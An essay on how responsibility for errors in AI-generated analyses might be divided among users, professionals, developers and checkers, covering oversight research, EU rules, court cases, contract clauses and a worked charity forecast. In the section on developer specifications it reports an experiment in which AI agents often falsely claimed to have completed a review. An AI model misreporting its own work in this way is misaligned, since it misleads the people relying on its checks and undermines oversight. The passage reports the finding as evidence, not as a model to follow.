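### Four answers to who is responsible

Most providers of public AI tools such as ChatGPT exclude any liability for what the tools produce, according to Mondaq's *Use of generative AI in government*, which leaves responsibility with the user. Employers often hold users responsible too. RIMPA's *Australian Department of Finance Releases New Guidance* (2026) reports that the department's staff must verify AI output and remain accountable for what they do with it. Users do choose the question, know what depends on the answer and can decide to ignore it.

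However, the power to ignore an answer is not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- They can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- They know enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- They control their own actions, which includes being able to stay attentive.
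- They want to reduce the risk.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. The shop owner can reject the revenue chart but cannot tell that it is wrong, so making the owner responsible would not make their review effective. But an owner who knows that the tool is often wrong and still risks the business on it is not excused, because they could at least have asked for help.

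Others would hold the professional who signs the work responsible. Clients pay professionals for judgement, and often cannot see whether a person exercised any. Kiley (2026), in *Rethinking contracts in the AI era*, warns that suppliers often use AI invisibly, and that contracts which assume human work may no longer be suitable. But a signature is useful only if the person signing understands the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood and could influence it. A partner who signs 50 forecasts in an afternoon can be blamed for errors but can hardly understand the work well enough to meet the second condition.

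Another option is to make companies that build or deploy AI systems liable. Catalini and colleagues favour making firms liable for harm from unverified AI agents, and expect firms to sell insured results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why developers of general-purpose tools resist this. If one forecast in 100 has an error that costs the user $20,000, the expected harm is $200 per forecast, ten times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. A liable developer would have to raise the price, refuse to make forecasts or test them better. If tests prevented nine tenths of the harm, they would save $180 per forecast.

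Full liability would be hard to administer, though. The developer does not know whether someone will use a forecast to order leaflets or to decide on a mortgage, and users may upload bad data. It would be easier to hold the developer liable when the tool skips a promised test, because a log can show whether the test ran.

The remaining candidate is an independent checker, who could examine either the analysis or the oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a company has appointed a reviewer, but finding out whether the reviewer catches errors takes an experiment. The value of an independent check also depends heavily on who pays the checker, as auditing shows.

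### Green's case against relying on human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise people's freedom to override the machine, and some demand "meaningful" human oversight without defining the term. Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. They accept wrong advice, often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms, and may trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation.

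Green's more original argument is that such policies can make matters worse. A promise of human review makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, its makers and the officials who bought it can blame the employee who used it.

In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs to be accurate, which a judge's discretion does not ensure.

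In another case, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief and the three companies behind the system all blamed the investigators. But the investigators had not chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

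Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight mixed rather than hopeless, because people have caught errors by automated systems in some studies and better designs can help. In one design, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without human input. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate.

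Gaube and colleagues reply differently, by dividing oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns across many outputs and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. Green could accept most of this, since the critique targets only human judgement at the moment of a decision.

Green's evidence comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the judge has to decide. Comparing a cash forecast's opening balance with a bank statement is far easier, so Green's critique does not show that this kind of review fails. The critique applies much better to the forecast's growth rate, where "reviewed by our finance team" may help to sell a number that nobody could test. A business could easily produce the evidence Green demands. Before telling clients that a human reviews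 everything, it could plant 20 errors in old reports and count how many its reviewers find.

### European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since people who had learned how truncated axes work still misjudged charts that used them.

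The high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include recruitment, evaluating employees, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets essential public benefits. Sales forecasts, management dashboards and board reports are not on the list. Even in a listed area, a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished, as William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains.

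None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty that covers ordinary business tools. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures that support this understanding.

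The EU AI Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. One of them requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility, however few errors the review caught. This exemption is close to the loophole Green describes.

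The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including AI systems. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, so a company that closes the wrong shop because of a faulty AI analysis cannot claim compensation under it.

### Courts, professions and government contracts

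Courts put the burden on the person who signs. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its claims have support, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on this rule, which predates ChatGPT by decades. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned lawyers that they must check AI research against authoritative sources.

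The international ethics code for accountants requires them to determine whether a technology's output is appropriate for the purpose before using it. Such codes apply to members of a profession, but anyone can call themselves a consultant or data analyst.

Governments can also set terms as customers. The law firm Maddocks points out that Australian government AI policies bind agencies but do not extend directly to suppliers, so suppliers' obligations have to be written into contracts. After the Deloitte case, the government's AI plan set out several changes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* lists a requirement, due by the end of 2025, for firms on two panels of approved suppliers to declare any planned use of AI. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* quotes a planned clause under which consultants remain fully responsible "regardless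 of whether generative AI is used".

The Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174* describes new clauses for when an agency has agreed to the use of AI. The supplier may use only the AI systems the agency approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

The records may be the most useful part. In the welfare review, Deloitte wrote that its staff had already reviewed the AI output, so a duty to run quality checks might have changed little, but records could have shown the department what the staff reviewed. The clauses in the email also do not specify a detection rate or who tests the checks.

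The Digital Transformation Agency has published model AI clauses, which buyers must select and tailor, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. One clause requires suppliers to get written approval before using AI. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* cautions that this clause is very broad and that agencies should not simply copy it. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) object that the clauses ignore the buyer's role. If the buyer controls the data that go into the AI system, the supplier may be unable to check the output.

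Many ordinary analyses fall outside all these rules.

| Analysis | Article 14 | Professional rules | Australian contract clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner asks an AI tool which shop to close | No | No | No |
| An in-house analyst builds a dashboard for the board | No | Only if the analyst belongs to a profession | No |
| A consultancy forecasts sales for a private company | No | Only if a member of a profession is responsible | No |
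| A consultancy reviews a programme for an Australian agency | No | Only if a member of a profession is responsible | If the contract includes them |
| An AI system scores employees in the EU for promotion | From December 2027 | Depends on who uses it | No |

General contract and negligence law still applies to the first three, but the person who lost money has to notice the error, prove it and afford a lawyer.

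### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written some of these duties into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, models should double-check their work and either express uncertainty about details they cannot confirm or leave them out. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

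The ranking gives an order but no distances, and the distances determine when a model should decline. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −w. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds

w / (1 + w).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. A general-purpose tool rarely has the information to work out this ratio of harm to good unless the user tells it what depends on the answer.

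Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a conscientious professional. Such a professional works carefully even if nobody will check, and is honest about what they did and did not do, how confident they are and what they got wrong. For an end reader, this is almost exactly the right standard.

Models do not yet reliably meet the standard set in a specification. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents from several developers, including Anthropic, often falsely claimed to have done a complete review. A specification also gives the reader no right to compensation when a model departs from it. A published specification is useful in practice because outsiders can test a model against it.

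### A forecast for a charity's board

An invented example shows how the burden could be divided. A small charity has a volunteer treasurer, one paid director and a board with no accountants. The treasurer gives an AI tool the bank records and a list of grants, and asks for a cash forecast, which the board will use to decide whether to hire a youth worker for £35,000 a year. A grant of £40,000 appears in both under slightly different names, and the tool counts it twice.

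| | True position (£ thousands) | AI forecast (£ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start of the year | 50 | 50 |
| Income | 200 | 240 |
| Spending | 220 | 220 |
| Cash at the end of the year | 30 | 70 |
| Cash at the end if the charity hires | −5 | 35 |

If the board relied on the AI forecast, it would hire the youth worker and run out of money. Each check should go to whoever can do it most easily.

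| Check | Who runs it | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Search both files for payments of the same size in the same month | The AI tool, before it shows the forecast | The £40,000 may be a duplicate |
| Compare each large grant with the funder's letter | The treasurer | There is one letter, so there is one grant |
| Ask whether the council will renew its funding | The director and the board | The forecast assumes that it will |
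| Plant duplicates in test files and count how many the tool finds | The developer, before release | How far to trust the search for duplicates |

The tool cannot settle the matter alone, because two real grants might be the same size, but it can reduce a search through hundreds of payments to one question that the treasurer can answer. The treasurer then signs a short statement listing the checks they made, rather than a general assurance that the forecast is right. The board signs off on the assumption about the council, since its members' knowledge of the council is a better guide than any software.

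If the forecast is wrong anyway, the charity will probably bear the loss, because the tool's terms are likely to exclude liability and a volunteer treasurer could rarely pay. In England and Wales, trustees also remain jointly responsible for a charity's decisions even when they delegate the work.

A better contract would divide losses according to who was responsible for each check. The developer would pay, up to a limit, if the tool reported a search for duplicates that it had not run. An accountant would pay if the charity had hired them to compare the grants with the letters and they had not done so. The charity would bear the loss if the council cut its funding, because no check could have ruled that out. A small charity cannot negotiate such terms with a large AI company, but a charity federation or a specialist software supplier might.

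The stakes determine whether to add another checker. Suppose that 3% of forecasts still contain a serious error after the tool and the treasurer have done their part. An outside accountant charges £1,500 and would find two thirds of these errors, which lowers the risk by two percentage points. The fee is worth paying only if an error would cost more than

£1,500 / 0.02 = £75,000.

| Decision | Cost of a serious error | Average saving from the accountant | Sensible checks |
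|---|---|---|---|
| Order leaflets | £300 | £6 | The tool's own tests |
| Hire a youth worker | £15,000 | £300 | The tool and the treasurer |
| Sign a long lease | £200,000 | £4,000 | The tool, the treasurer and the accountant |

The board may have a cheaper option than the accountant. It could hire the youth worker for six months or wait until the grant arrives. Either would reduce what the board would lose if it were wrong.

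*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person deciding each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. For example, if the charity used an AI system on a council's behalf to assess who qualifies for essential assistance, an error could leave a family without help even though the charity lost no money. In the EU, that use would be on the high-risk list, and the oversight rules would apply to a new system from December 2027.
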